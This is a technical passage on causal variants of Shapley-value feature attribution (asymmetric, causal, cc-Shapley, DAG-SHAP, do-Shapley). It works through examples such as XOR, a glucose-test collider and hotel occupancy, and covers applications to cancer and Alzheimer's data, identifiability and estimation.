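Whichever feature comes second adds ½, so each gets ¼ when the two orderings have equal weight. Now suppose the analyst draws an arrow of zero strength from x1 to x2. The data, the model and all the values of v stay the same, but only the ordering with x1 first is now allowed, so the Shapley values change to 0 for x1 and ½ for x2. Heskes and colleagues found the same jump when they trained neural networks on simulated data.

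The example has the same structure as f = x1 × x2, and the condition for marginal values explains when such a jump can happen. If the features are independent, conditional and marginal values are equal, so the order makes no difference to an additive model. In the two-feature example, the value of x1 when it comes first is 10 times the correlation, which falls smoothly to zero as the correlation does. The objection therefore applies to models with interactions, and neural networks and tree-based models usually have many. An analyst can check for the problem by computing marginal values with and without the ordering. Any real difference comes from interactions rather than from information that causes carry about their effects.

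Frye and colleagues had already warned that a wrong causal order would cancel the benefits of the method. They advise users to include causal knowledge only after an expert has verified it, and accept this responsibility in exchange for a flexible method. This is a reasonable answer to worries about mistakes in the order, which is an assumption the user has to defend.

It is a weaker answer to the XOR example, where an expert might know that x1 happened first, and putting it first would still take away all its credit. The ½ for x2 correctly measures what x2 adds once x1 is known, but it would be a mistake to conclude that x1 is unimportant. A finite sample often can't distinguish a weak effect from no effect, so the values may depend on an arrow that the data neither support nor rule out.

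Heskes and colleagues accept that asymmetric weights may be preferable when there is a clear order in time, partly because people tend to credit or blame the first event in a chain. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a more gradual approach that combines strict rules about the order with adjustable priorities for individual features. In the XOR example, raising the weight on the ordering with x1 first from ½ to 1 steadily lowers the value of x1 from ¼ to 0. Lee and colleagues recommend varying the priorities to see how much the results depend on them.

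### Computing over the allowed orderings

A causal order rules out many orderings but can still leave far too many to go through one by one. van de Wiel and colleagues reduce the work by grouping the orderings by coalition, as the ordinary Shapley formula does. If S is an allowed coalition, its weight for feature i is

w_i(S) = (orderings of S) × (orderings of the features after i) / (orderings of all features)

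where each count includes only the allowed orderings. For example, suppose genes G must come before disease stage D, and age C can go anywhere. The allowed orderings are GDC, GCD and CGD. For D, the coalition {G} has weight ⅓ and {G, C} has weight ⅔. The empty coalition and {C} have no weight, because D cannot join before G.

The weights differ between features, unlike in the ordinary formula, so analysts can't use the standard weighted least squares method to sample coalitions when there are too many to list. Van de Wiel and colleagues propose drawing a random allowed ordering, cutting it at a random point and using the features before the cut as the coalition. They then correct for some coalitions being more likely to come up than others.

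In *Beyond Shapley*, a paper for an Argentine computing conference, Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026) group the orderings that a causal graph allows by which features come before the one of interest, since that feature's contribution is the same for every ordering in a group. For tree-shaped causal graphs, their algorithm finds the groups and counts the orderings in each without listing the orderings. A simplified version of Child, a standard test network, has 741 billion allowed orderings but only about 2,000 groups per feature on average, and the algorithm found all the groups in under a second. The groups depend only on the graph, so an analyst can reuse them after retraining the model.

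They also prove that restricting the orderings can make an intractable problem tractable. In a naive Bayes distribution, one feature causes all the others, which are independent once its value is known. Under this distribution, exact conditional Shapley values are hard to compute even for a model that uses only one feature. If causes must come first, every ordering starts with the common cause, and the remaining features are independent given its value. The calculation is then as easy as with independent features, a case where fast algorithms exist for decision trees.

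For other graphs, Companeetz and colleagues draw allowed orderings at random. They build each ordering one feature at a time, choosing the next feature with probability proportional to the number of allowed orderings that continue with it. Counting these orderings is hard in general but feasible for sparse graphs. On Child, drawing 1,000 orderings took about a second and gave an average relative error of about 8%, with the largest relative errors for values close to zero.

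In these tests, the researchers generated the data from the network and used the same network as the causal graph, so they could calculate v exactly for the decision trees they explained. Analysts seldom have this advantage. With real data, estimating v is usually harder than choosing the orderings, even for asymmetric values. Companeetz and colleagues also warn that the arrows in such a network describe a probability distribution and don't necessarily represent causes.

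### Weighing genes against clinical variables

van de Wiel and colleagues applied asymmetric values to a common question in medicine, which is how much genetic data contribute to a prognosis when doctors already have clinical information. Their data cover 845 patients with colorectal cancer, of whom 253 had a relapse or other event. The features are the activity of 500 genes, two summaries of the genetic data, the stage of the tumour, and the patient's age, gender and tumour site. The best model was a random forest with separate settings for the genes and the other variables.

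They measured performance with the C-index, roughly the share of pairs of patients for whom the model correctly predicts who will relapse first. Random guessing scores 0.5. The full model scored 0.754 on 169 test patients, and a model without any genetic data scored 0.731. Removing the genes lowers the score by only 0.023 because tumour stage carries much of the same information and can replace most of what they contributed.

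The researchers assumed that genes affect the stage of the disease and not the other way round, and left the order of the other features open. They then divided the 0.254 by which the model beats guessing:

| Feature | Ordinary conditional values | Genes before stage |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic data | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Tumour stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Age | 0.021 | 0.010 |
| Gender | 0.010 | 0.008 |
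| Tumour site | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The genes' share of the credit rose from 51% to 68%. The other two models in the study showed the same pattern, and in a linear one the genes' value nearly doubled, from 0.075 to 0.143.

About a third of the genes' gain came from age, gender and tumour site, although the assumption concerned only genes and stage. Some of this may be chance, because there were few test patients. But requiring genes to come before stage also tends to move them ahead of the other features. In the three-feature example, G comes before C in two of the three allowed orderings, compared with half of all orderings.

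The ordering also affected statistical significance. The researchers tested whether each feature's Shapley values helped predict the patients' outcomes, given the values of the other features. For the two summaries of the genetic data, the p-value was 0.10 with ordinary Shapley values and 0.007 with genes first. The lower p-value depends on a causal assumption, which a reader who saw only that result might not realise.

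That assumption is plausible for mutations that start a cancer, but less certain for gene activity, which may change as a tumour grows. Van de Wiel and colleagues warn against reading the values as causal effects without further assumptions. They chose asymmetric values over causal ones partly because they didn't know how the genes and the patients' other characteristics came to be correlated.

The figures 0.023 and 0.173 are both correct, but they measure different things. A hospital deciding whether to buy a genetic test for patients whose tumour stage it already knows should use 0.023. If the assumed order is right, 0.173 is more relevant to a researcher who wants to know how much of the prognosis can be traced back to the genes, including their influence through tumour stage.

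## Setting features by intervention: causal Shapley values

Causal Shapley values keep all the orderings and change the value function instead. Heskes and colleagues define it as

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Missing features shift only if the known ones affect them, so the analyst needs at least a partial causal graph of the features. This graph describes the features in the real world, whereas Janzing and colleagues apply the do-operator to the program's inputs.

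When all orderings have equal weight, causal Shapley values satisfy all four axioms. A feature that the model does not use can still get credit if it affects one that the model uses. Combining this value function with orderings that place causes before their effects gives asymmetric causal Shapley values.

### Direct and indirect effects

When a feature i joins a coalition S, its own input to the model changes from a random value to x_i, and the distribution of the features that are still missing may shift as well. Heskes and colleagues separate these two changes by making them one at a time. With X_R for the features that are still missing after i joins, the whole contribution is

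total = E[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) | do(x_S, x_i)] − E[f(x_S, X_i, X_R) | do(x_S)]

and its two parts are

direct = E[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) | do(x_S)] − E[f(x_S, X_i, X_R) | do(x_S)]

indirect = E[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) | do(x_S, x_i)] − E[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) | do(x_S)]

Both parts contain E[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) | do(x_S)], in which the model receives x_i but the missing features keep the distribution they have when only x_S is set. This term cancels when the parts are added, leaving the total effect. Averaging each part over the orderings splits the Shapley value into a direct and an indirect effect.

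The split is easier to see in a model that uses both features, f = 10 × x1 + 10 × x2, than in f = 10 × x2. Suppose that x1 causes x2, with the same case (x1 = 1, x2 = 2) and the same correlation of 0.8. The output is 30, and the average output is 0.

| Ordering | x1 direct | x1 indirect | x2 direct | x2 indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 first | 10 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| x2 first | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
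| Average | 10 | 4 | 16 | 0 |

When x1 comes first, it adds 10 through its own term and another 8 by raising the expected value of x2 to 0.8. Feature x2 then adds 12, because its term rises from the expected 8 to 20. When x2 comes first, it adds the full 20. It is already fixed at 2 when x1 joins, so x1 can't change it and adds only 10. Averaging over the two orders gives causal Shapley values of 14 for x1 and 16 for x2.

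The marginal values are 10 and 20, with no indirect part because the missing features never respond. The conditional values total 6 and 24. They can be split in the same way by observing features instead of setting them, but the result is hard to interpret causally. A high x2 is evidence of a high x1, so x2 gets an "indirect effect" of 8 through x1, even though x2 doesn't affect x1.

A causal Shapley value can differ from a feature's total effect, although Heskes and colleagues describe it as explaining that effect. The 4 in the table is only half of the 8 that x1 contributes through x2, because the average includes the ordering in which x2 is set first and can no longer respond to x1. Setting x1 to 1 would move the expected prediction by 18, the total effect in the first row, rather than by the Shapley value of 14.

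### One correlation, four causal structures

In the original example, f = 10 × x2, only v(x1 known) depends on why the two features are correlated. Heskes and colleagues compare four possible reasons:

- **x1 causes x2**, as the season affects the temperature. Setting x1 to 1 raises the expected x2 to 0.8, so v(x1 known) = 8.
- **x2 causes x1**, so that x1 is the temperature and x2 the season. Heating the air doesn't change the season, so v(x1 known) = 0.
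- **A hidden common cause** affects both. For example, a genetic predisposition might lead to both obesity and sleep apnoea, a condition that interrupts breathing during sleep. Setting one leaves the other alone, so v(x1 known) = 0.
- **Mutual influence** links them, with obesity worsening apnoea and apnoea worsening obesity. Setting one shifts the other to the level that normally accompanies it, so v(x1 known) = 8.

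With both orderings, a value of 8 gives Shapley values of 4 for x1 and 16 for x2, and a value of 0 gives 0 for x1 and 20 for x2. The table lists the value for x1 first.

| Method | x1 causes x2 | x2 causes x1 | Hidden common cause | Mutual influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (0, 20) | (0, 20) | (0, 20) | (0, 20) |
| Conditional | (4, 16) | (4, 16) | (4, 16) | (4, 16) |
| Asymmetric | (8, 12) | (0, 20) | (4, 16) | (4, 16) |
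| Causal | (4, 16) | (0, 20) | (0, 20) | (4, 16) |
| Asymmetric causal | (8, 12) | (0, 20) | (0, 20) | (4, 16) |

The first two rows don't vary because those methods use no causal information. Asymmetric values depend on the direction of an arrow, but they are the same in the last two columns, where neither feature comes first. Only the two causal methods distinguish a hidden common cause from mutual influence. The difference matters to a doctor, because treating a patient's obesity would relieve the apnoea if the two conditions influenced each other, but not if both came from the same genes.

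In this example, the causal values are the same, (4, 16), when x1 causes x2 and under mutual influence. The model doesn't use x1, so any effect of x2 on x1 doesn't change the output. With f = 10 × x1 + 10 × x2, the causal values are different for all four structures: (14, 16), (2, 28), (10, 20) and (6, 24).

Causal values also avoid the sudden jump that asymmetric values make when an analyst adds an arrow of zero strength. In the XOR example, each feature keeps its ¼ because setting x1 has no effect on x2 and both orderings still count. When Heskes and colleagues simulated increasingly strong links between the two features, the causal values moved gradually away from the marginal ones. A wrong arrow between strongly correlated features still distorts the values. Reversing the arrow from x1 to x2 in the table changes the credit for x1 from 4 to 0.

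Which row is best depends partly on what people expect from an explanation. Heskes and colleagues appeal to norm theory, a psychological account in which people explain an event by comparing it with a more normal alternative. The same warm temperature is more unusual in winter than in autumn, but marginal values don't reflect this because their baseline for temperature is the same in every season. This is a reasonable argument against marginal values for a general audience, but Heskes and colleagues did not test it on people, and they call for user studies.

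### Setting an effect without its cause

With two features, causal Shapley values average equally over two orderings, one of which sets the effect before the cause. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object that the effect then gets credit for the part of its value that came from the cause. In their example, X1 is uniform between 0 and 1, X2 is X1 plus an independent amount with the same distribution, and the outcome is the larger of X1 and X2. When X1 = 1 and X2 = 2, setting X2 to 2 by itself brings the outcome to 2, although X2 is high partly because X1 is. The causal Shapley values are 0.75 for X1 and 1.25 for X2.

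Sun and colleagues propose DAG-SHAP, which treats the arrows of the causal graph as the players. The arrow from X1 to X2 has to join before the arrow from X2 to the outcome, and a feature's value is the sum of the values of the arrows that leave it. X1 then gets 1.5 and X2 gets 0.5, which reverses the ranking.

The reversal depends on the starting point. These calculations take the outcome to be 0 when nothing is known, but its average is 1. Shapley attributions usually start from the average, which gives causal values of 0.25 and 0.75 and a DAG-SHAP value of 0.5 for each feature. The objection still holds after this correction, because X2 still gets less once it loses the inherited part. Whether it should lose that part depends on the question being asked. How X2 usually gets its value matters when tracing an outcome back to its origins, but not to someone who can set X2 directly.

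DAG-SHAP also has a milder form of the problem with zero-strength arrows. For f = x1 × x2 with independent features and the case (1, 2), its values are 1 and 1 without an arrow between the features. Adding a zero-strength arrow from x1 to x2 changes them to ⅔ and 1⅓, compared with 0 and 2 for asymmetric values.

Setting an effect before its cause also creates unrealistic inputs. If the temperature is set to 30 degrees and the season is missing, the season keeps its usual distribution, so the model may have to predict for 30 degrees in January. The same happens when features share a hidden common cause. Causal values can therefore depend on outputs that the training data didn't constrain, just as marginal values can. One remedy is ManifoldShap, which restricts the calculation to realistic points.

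In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) compared attributions directly with causal effects. They simulated data from known causal models and trained a Lasso on each data set. For each case, they calculated how much setting a feature to its observed value instead of a baseline changes the expected prediction. They held the other root features (those with no causes among the features) at their observed values. For the root features, causal Shapley values ranked the effects almost correctly, while conditional values did much worse.

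This is good evidence that causal values work as designed when the graph is right. Michiels and colleagues computed them from the true causal mechanisms, so the test doesn't show how they perform with an estimated or mistaken graph. Because the causal effects need not add up to the prediction, the test also compares only rankings, not sizes, so a method could halve every indirect effect and still do well.

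Their own method, causal integrated gradients, ranked the root features slightly better. It follows a path from a baseline to the case and uses the model's gradients to pass credit back along the causal graph. It cut the running time from hours to minutes, whereas the time needed for exact causal Shapley values grows exponentially with the number of features. It needs a model with usable gradients, so it doesn't work for random forests or boosted trees.

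### Chain graphs: working from a partial order

Few analysts have a complete causal graph. Even when they do, hidden causes can make it impossible to calculate the effect of an intervention from observed data. Heskes and colleagues therefore require only a partial causal order and one judgement about each group of features. Together these define a causal chain graph, which has arrows between groups and undirected links within them.

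Their analysis of data from an Alzheimer's disease study illustrates the method. They trained a small neural network to distinguish people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment from healthy people. Its seven features were age, gender, education, the number of copies of the risk gene APOE4, the proteins amyloid beta and phosphorylated tau, and FDG, which measures the brain's use of glucose. The procedure has four steps:

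1. **Group the features** whose order is unknown or disputed. Heskes and colleagues put age, gender, education and APOE4 in one group, amyloid beta in another, and FDG and tau in a third.
2. **Order the groups** so that causes come before effects. Here the order is the one in which step 1 lists them.
3. **Mark each group's leftover correlation**, meaning any correlation that the earlier groups don't explain, as the result of either confounding or mutual influence. Heskes and colleagues chose confounding for the first and third groups. A group with one feature needs no mark.
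4. **Sample group by group**, starting with the first. Draw each group's missing features from their distribution given all the earlier groups, using known values where there are any and drawn values elsewhere. In a group with mutual influence, also take account of the group's own known features. In a confounded group, ignore them.

Suppose only age and tau are known. The analyst first draws gender, education and APOE4 from their overall distribution, ignoring age because the group is confounded. The analyst next draws amyloid beta given the person's age and the three drawn values, then FDG given all the features in the first two groups but not tau. The analyst runs the model on the completed case, repeats the procedure many times and averages the outputs. In a conditional calculation, by contrast, the value of tau would influence every draw.

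Heskes and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the correct interventional distribution for a chain graph. If e(g) stands for all the features in groups earlier than g, their theorem is

p(X_R | do(X_S = x_S)) = Π_{g confounded} p(X_{R∩g} | X_{R∩e(g)}, x_{S∩e(g)}) × Π_{g mutual} p(X_{R∩g} | X_{R∩e(g)}, x_{S∩e(g)}, x_{S∩g})

Here R∩g is the set of missing features in group g, and S∩g is the set of known ones. The distribution after an intervention is a product of ordinary conditional distributions, one for each group. The two products differ only in x_{S∩g}, the group's own known values. The right-hand side contains no do-operator, so the analyst can estimate all of it from observed data.

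The proof uses Pearl's rules for the do-operator. Setting a feature can't change anything in an earlier group, so the analyst can ignore interventions on later groups. Setting a feature in an earlier group has the same effect on later groups as observing it. Within a group, setting a feature breaks its link with the others if a hidden cause produced the link, but not if the features affect one another.

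The rule about earlier groups holds only if no hidden cause connects features in different groups. A hidden cause of both education and amyloid beta would break this assumption, and a chain graph of this kind cannot represent it. The analyst can mark a group as partly confounded and partly mutually interacting only by splitting it.

Several other variants are special cases of the theorem. If all the features form a single confounded group, causal values equal marginal values. If they form a single group with mutual influence, causal values equal conditional values. If every group has mutual influence and only causes-first orderings count, asymmetric causal values equal ordinary asymmetric values, because the known features never come later than the missing ones in those orderings, so setting them gives the same result as observing them.

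In the Alzheimer's data, the features depended on each other fairly weakly, so marginal and causal values were similar. Asymmetric causal values put more emphasis on APOE4, a known risk factor for changes in amyloid beta, and gave it all the credit for its indirect effect. This example shows that causal information makes little difference when features are nearly independent, but it can't show which explanation is right.

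#### Computing causal values in practice

Heskes and colleagues adapted the shapr package for their calculations and assumed that the features were jointly normal. Olsen says in *Asymmetric and causal Shapley value explanations* that the package now supports causal values with all its sampling methods. The regression methods don't work for causal values because they predict the model's output from observed features rather than from features that someone has set. The user supplies an ordered list of groups and a true-or-false value for confounding in each group. Jullum and colleagues note that these options are off by default, so the package computes conditional values unless the user changes them.

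Heskes and colleagues' pseudocode draws the missing features of a confounded group independently, but their theorem draws them jointly. The joint version is correct because a hidden cause still connects the features that have not been set. Code that follows the pseudocode gives the right values for an additive model but can give wrong ones if the model has interactions.

The held-out error MSE_v can't be used to test causal values, because the conditional value function always has the lowest expected error. In the two-feature example with a hidden common cause, the correct causal value function is the marginal one, which has a much higher error than the conditional one. The analyst can still use MSE_v to choose a method for estimating the conditional distributions in the theorem.

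Most applications so far are in medicine and public health. Bucur's *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values* lists studies of the spread of COVID-19 in the United States and of deaths among dialysis patients.

### Explaining the outcome: cc-Shapley

A model's output is always an effect of its inputs, even when the real outcome is a cause of them. Diabetes raises blood glucose, but a model that diagnoses diabetes calculates its prediction from the glucose reading. Causal Shapley values explain the prediction. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe propose causal context Shapley values for researchers who want to learn about the outcome itself.

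Their main example is a patient who ignores instructions and eats breakfast before a glucose test. The reading is

G = 85 + 0.4 × C + 40 × Y + noise

where C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25. Y is 1 for the 15% of patients who have diabetes and 0 for the rest, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast has no effect on whether someone has diabetes, and the two are independent.

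Consider a patient with a reading of 140 after a large breakfast of C = 100. Given the reading alone, the probability of diabetes is 61%. Given both the reading and the breakfast, it is only 2%, because the breakfast accounts for most of the high reading. The conditional calculation is then as follows, in percentage points:

- Breakfast adds 0 when it comes first and 2 − 61 = −59 when it comes second, so its value is about −30.
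- Glucose adds 61 − 15 = 46 when it comes first and 2 − 15 = −13 when it comes second, so its value is about 17.

The two values add up to −13, the difference between this patient's probability and the average. But someone who saw negative values for large breakfasts might conclude that eating a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

The glucose reading is a collider because arrows run into it from two other variables, breakfast and diabetes. Collider bias is the correlation that appears between two independent causes once their common effect is known. It arises because evidence for one cause makes the other less necessary as an explanation. Breakfast is a suppressor variable. It carries no information about diabetes on its own, but it improves the diagnosis by letting the doctor subtract its effect from the reading. Definitions of suppression vary, and Martin and Haufe treat suppression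 and collider bias as two aspects of the same phenomenon.

Causal Shapley values don't remove the negative credit. At a given glucose reading, a good model predicts a lower risk after a larger breakfast. If someone sets the reading to 140 and draws breakfasts from the whole population, the average prediction is about 73%. Adding the actual breakfast reduces it to 2%, so its causal Shapley value is about −35. Martin and Haufe found the same pattern in causal values for simulated patients.

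#### Observing one feature and setting the rest

cc-Shapley treats the feature under study differently from its context, meaning the features that are already in the coalition. The contribution of feature i in the context S is

E[Y | x_i, do(x_S)] − E[Y | do(x_S)]

and the final value is the average over contexts with the usual Shapley weights. The feature under study is observed, but the context is set by intervention, which cuts the arrows into it. A collider whose value someone has set is no longer evidence about its causes. If someone could set the patient's glucose to 140, the reading would tell the doctor nothing about diabetes or breakfast. The value for breakfast is then 0 in either position.

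The value for glucose remains 17. Nothing in the example affects breakfast, so setting it and observing it are equivalent. Glucose has to be observed, because setting it wouldn't change whether the patient has diabetes. If the method set every feature, both values would be 0.

These values add up to 17, which would suggest an above-average risk, but the patient's probability of diabetes is 13 points below average, so the values don't divide up the prediction. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that efficiency fails in general. Efficiency depends on a single game v, whereas cc-Shapley observes a feature when studying it and sets the same feature when it is part of the context. Despite the name, the results are not Shapley values in the strict sense, and an analyst shouldn't plot them as shares of a prediction.

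The zero for breakfast is the right answer for a scientist looking for features associated with diabetes. It is less useful to a doctor who wants to know why the estimated risk is only 2% despite such a high reading, because the breakfast is the reason the estimate is so low.

#### Results on simulated and real data

Martin and Haufe prove that a feature gets a cc-Shapley value of zero if the causal graph implies that it is independent of the outcome. Studying each feature on its own would be a simpler way to achieve this, but it would miss interactions such as XOR.

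They also generated 3,000 linear causal models with eight features each. In every model, they measured how strongly one feature predicted the outcome by itself, with a second feature observed, and with the second feature set. When the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it often changed the first feature's coefficient substantially, but setting it left the coefficient almost unchanged. An algorithm recovered the causal graphs from the data alone, but it needs linear relationships and noise that isn't normally distributed, and the simulated data met both conditions. The experiment tested a single context rather than complete cc-Shapley values.

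A second simulation replaced breakfast with body mass index. In this model, a higher index raises the risk of diabetes, and both the index and diabetes raise two measures of blood sugar. The conditional Shapley values for a high index were negative, as if it reduced the risk, while the cc-Shapley values were positive. The two blood sugar measures have no effect on the index or on diabetes, so setting them changes neither, and the cc-Shapley value of the index is its association with diabetes when considered alone.

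The real data were measurements of eight proteins in cells, from a 2005 study that also published a causal graph. Martin and Haufe used seven to predict the level of the eighth, PKA. Considered alone, a high level of the protein PKC was associated with slightly more PKA. PKC's conditional Shapley values were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values stayed slightly positive. The protein P38 had negative conditional values in many cases where its level was high, and its cc-Shapley values were again closer to its simple association with PKA.

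This is weaker evidence than the simulations because nobody knows the correct attributions. A feature's importance can legitimately change when other features are taken into account, so agreement with the simple association doesn't prove cc-Shapley is right. The values are also for new cases generated from a fitted causal model, so any mistakes in the graph or the fit would affect the results.

cc-Shapley requires more causal knowledge than the chain-graph method. It needs a complete graph and assumes that there are no hidden common causes, whereas a chain graph allows them within a group. It is also expensive. Seven features have 448 combinations of a feature and a context, and the basic method fits a separate predictive model for each. Martin and Haufe leave faster approximations to later work.

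## Supplying causal knowledge and testing how much depends on it

Asymmetric and causal Shapley values depend on causal information that the analyst has to supply. Marginal values need none, as Janzing and colleagues point out, and conditional values need only the features' joint distribution. Requirements vary widely across the variants. *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* (Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2022) proposed do-Shapley values, shown in the last row of the table, for attributing a real outcome instead of a model's prediction.

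| Variant | Causal information required |
|---|---|
| Marginal | None |
| Conditional | None |
| ManifoldShap | None, if the interventions are on the program's inputs |
| Asymmetric | A partial causal order |
| Causal | A partial causal order and a judgement about confounding in each group, or a full causal graph |
| DAG-SHAP | A full causal graph of the features |
| cc-Shapley | A full causal graph of the features and the outcome, with no hidden common causes |
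| do-Shapley | A full causal graph of the features and the outcome, with every hidden common cause marked |

A partial order is often easy to justify from timing. For example, a person's age comes before their education. A full graph requires a decision about every pair of features, and ten features have 45 pairs. *Shapley Sets* (2023) repeats an argument that having to specify the causal structure limits adoption of these methods. *CAGE* (2024), which explains a model's behaviour over a whole data set, uses the same partial order and confounding judgements as causal Shapley values instead of a full graph.

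### When observed data are enough

Causal Shapley values depend on what would happen if someone set a feature's value, but most data are collected without anyone doing so. An interventional expectation is identifiable if the causal graph and the distribution of the observed data together determine its value.

Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, use the example of salaries. Age affects both education and salary, and education affects salary partly through seniority. The average salary if everyone had a degree is then

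E[salary | do(degree)] = Σ_a E[salary | degree, age = a] × p(age = a)

Ordinary staff records contain everything on the right-hand side. The equation leaves out seniority because it is a consequence of education, and holding it fixed would remove part of education's effect on salary. If nobody recorded age, it would be a hidden common cause of education and salary, and the analyst could not tell how much of the graduates' higher pay came from their degrees and how much from their age.

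Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, show that more data would not solve the problem. In their example, a hidden variable U determines X exactly, so X = U. Compare two possible worlds:

- In the first, Y = X − U + noise.
- In the second, Y = noise.

Since X always equals U, the two cancel in the first world, and both worlds produce identical data in which Y is unrelated to X. But if someone sets X to 1, U does not change with it. The expected value of Y rises to 1 in the first world and stays at 0 in the second.

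A hidden common cause is harmless in some graphs. In the two-feature example, f = 10 × x2 and the features have a correlation of 0.8. If a hidden cause produces the whole correlation, setting x1 does not change x2, and v(x1 known) is 0. A hidden cause is a problem when x1 also affects x2. If that effect accounts for an unknown part a of the correlation, v(x1 known) is 10 × a, which could be anything from 0 to 8, or outside that range if the hidden cause pushes the two features in opposite directions.

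The chain graphs of Heskes and colleagues always give a single answer because they rule out, by assumption, an arrow and a hidden cause occurring together. An analyst who suspects both should not take that answer as evidence that the data determine it.

When the aim is to explain a model, only hidden causes among the features matter, because the inputs fully determine the output. do-Shapley values use the real outcome Y instead:

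v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

Hidden causes that a feature shares with the outcome can therefore also prevent identification.

With many features, testing every coalition separately would be impractical. Jung and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the do-Shapley values to be identifiable, which a computer can check quickly. No feature may be linked to a variable it directly affects through a hidden common cause, or through a chain of variables in which each neighbouring pair shares a hidden common cause. Witter and colleagues later found a necessary and sufficient condition, which is that the effect of setting each feature on its own is identifiable. The effect of setting any combination of features is then identifiable too. For 20 features, 20 tests with a standard algorithm are therefore enough, and the analyst can run them before fitting anything.

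These tests assume the graph is correct. They can show that a question can't be answered with a particular graph, but a graph that passes may still be wrong.

### Estimating do-Shapley values

Jung and colleagues' motivating example is a video streaming company that wants to know how sales calls, discounts, reported bugs and other factors contribute to keeping its customers. The company can run a predictive model on any inputs, but it can't freely set these factors for its actual customers. If the outcome Y is a model's output, do-Shapley values are the same as causal Shapley values.

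A feature that doesn't cause the outcome gets a do-Shapley value of zero, however well it predicts. This suits the streaming company but not a doctor diagnosing a disease from its symptoms, because every symptom would get a value of zero. *cc-Shapley* addresses that case by observing the feature under study instead of setting it.

If no hidden common causes exist, the value function is

E[Y | do(x_S)] = Σ E[Y | x_S, x_R] × Π_{i in R} p(x_i given all features before i)

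The sum runs over the possible values of the missing features R, while the known features keep their set values. Jung and colleagues propose three ways to estimate this sum. The earlier hotel example illustrates them. Hotels are 90% full in summer and 50% full in winter, the seasons are equally long, and 95% of the 25-degree days fall in summer. If the temperature is set to 25 degrees, the correct expected occupancy is 70%.

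- **Regression** predicts occupancy from temperature and season. The analyst averages the predictions for a 25-degree day over the two seasons, which gives (90 + 50)/2 = 70%.
- **Inverse probability weighting** uses only the days that reached 25 degrees, and weights each by one over the probability of such a day in its season. These days are 19 times as common in summer, so each winter one counts 19 times as much. The 95 summer days and 5 winter days in every hundred then have equal total weight, and the average is again 70%.
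- **Double machine learning** starts from the regression estimate and adds the weighted average of the regression's errors.

The third method is the most robust because it needs only the regression or the weights to be right, not both. Suppose the regression wrongly predicts 60% for winter and so estimates 75% overall. Its error on warm winter days is −10 points, and those days have half the weight, so the correction of −5 points lowers the estimate to 70%. If the regression is right but the weights are wrong, the errors average zero and the correction doesn't bias the estimate. When an analyst sets several features, each method repeats its step for each feature in causal order.

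Jung and colleagues tested the estimators on simulated data from three graphs with three features each, using 100 to 1,000 cases. All three estimators did about equally well when the fitted regressions and probabilities were accurate. When they added errors that shrank slowly as the sample grew, double machine learning was more accurate and varied less. It also approached the right answer when either the regression or the weights had the wrong form.

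They also compared the feature rankings with the true do-Shapley ranking. The rank correlations for double machine learning were 1.0, 0.8 and 0.93 on the three graphs, against −0.28, −0.74 and 0.52 for conditional Shapley values. Conditional values were never meant to measure causal effects, so these results are weak evidence about their quality for other purposes. But they show how badly conditional values can mislead someone who interprets them as causal effects.

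The protection covers only mistakes in the fitted regressions and probabilities. If nobody recorded the season in the hotel example, and the analyst drew an arrow from temperature to occupancy, all three estimators would give 88%, the occupancy on days that happen to be warm. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that the graph is correct.

### One causal model for every coalition

Using a separate formula for each coalition is laborious. Jung and colleagues also developed their estimators for only two types of graph, those without hidden common causes and those in which no feature affects another. Parafita and colleagues instead fit a single structural causal model, which has an equation that computes each variable from its direct causes and random noise. To evaluate a coalition, the analyst replaces the equations for its features with fixed values, simulates the other variables many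 times and averages the outcome.

If an effect is identifiable, any model with the right graph that reproduces the distribution of the observed data will give the correct answer, even if its equations differ from those in nature. If the effect isn't identifiable, the simulation still produces a number. In Witter and colleagues' example, a fitted model could match either world, and nothing would warn the analyst that the other was equally possible. Identifiability therefore has to be tested before the simulation is run.

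In 30 repeated simulations, Parafita and colleagues compared a linear causal model with three more flexible ones. The models that fitted the data better also gave more accurate do-Shapley values, and the linear model did worst. A model's fit to held-out data is a useful check on its equations but a much poorer check on its causal arrows. With two jointly normal features, for example, a model in which x1 causes x2 fits exactly as well as one in which x2 causes x1.

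The Shapley values for a real outcome add up to the expected outcome for someone with these features minus the overall average. Suppose an employee earns 50,000, but the model's expected salary for someone with their features is 45,000. The features explain the difference between 45,000 and the average salary, and the remaining 5,000 is unexplained. Parafita and colleagues prove that this unexplained amount is the Shapley value of the noise if the noise is additive and the outcome shares no hidden cause with the features.

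#### Coalitions that share a value

The causal graph can also reduce the number of simulations. In a chain A → B → Y, setting A makes no difference once B is fixed, so v(A, B) = v(B). Parafita and colleagues' algorithm goes through a coalition from the latest feature to the earliest and drops each feature whose paths to the outcome all pass through other members of the coalition. It then runs a simulation only if it has no stored result for the reduced coalition.

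On random graphs with up to 20 features, the share of coalitions that needed a simulation approached the probability of an arrow between any two variables. When that probability was 10%, the algorithm avoided about 90% of the evaluations. With 100 features and 1,000 sampled orderings, the saving was smaller. One explanation took 26 minutes without caching, 25 with ordinary caching and 21 with the algorithm. Fitting the linear causal model took 16 seconds.

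Witter and colleagues find all the groups of coalitions that share a value and simulate each group once. Their algorithm starts with the full set of features. It removes, one at a time, each feature that still has an open path to the outcome, and repeats this for every new set it reaches. It then multiplies each group's value by a combined Shapley weight. A chain of 20 features has 1,048,576 coalitions but only 21 groups, because the value depends only on which known feature, if any, is closest to the outcome.

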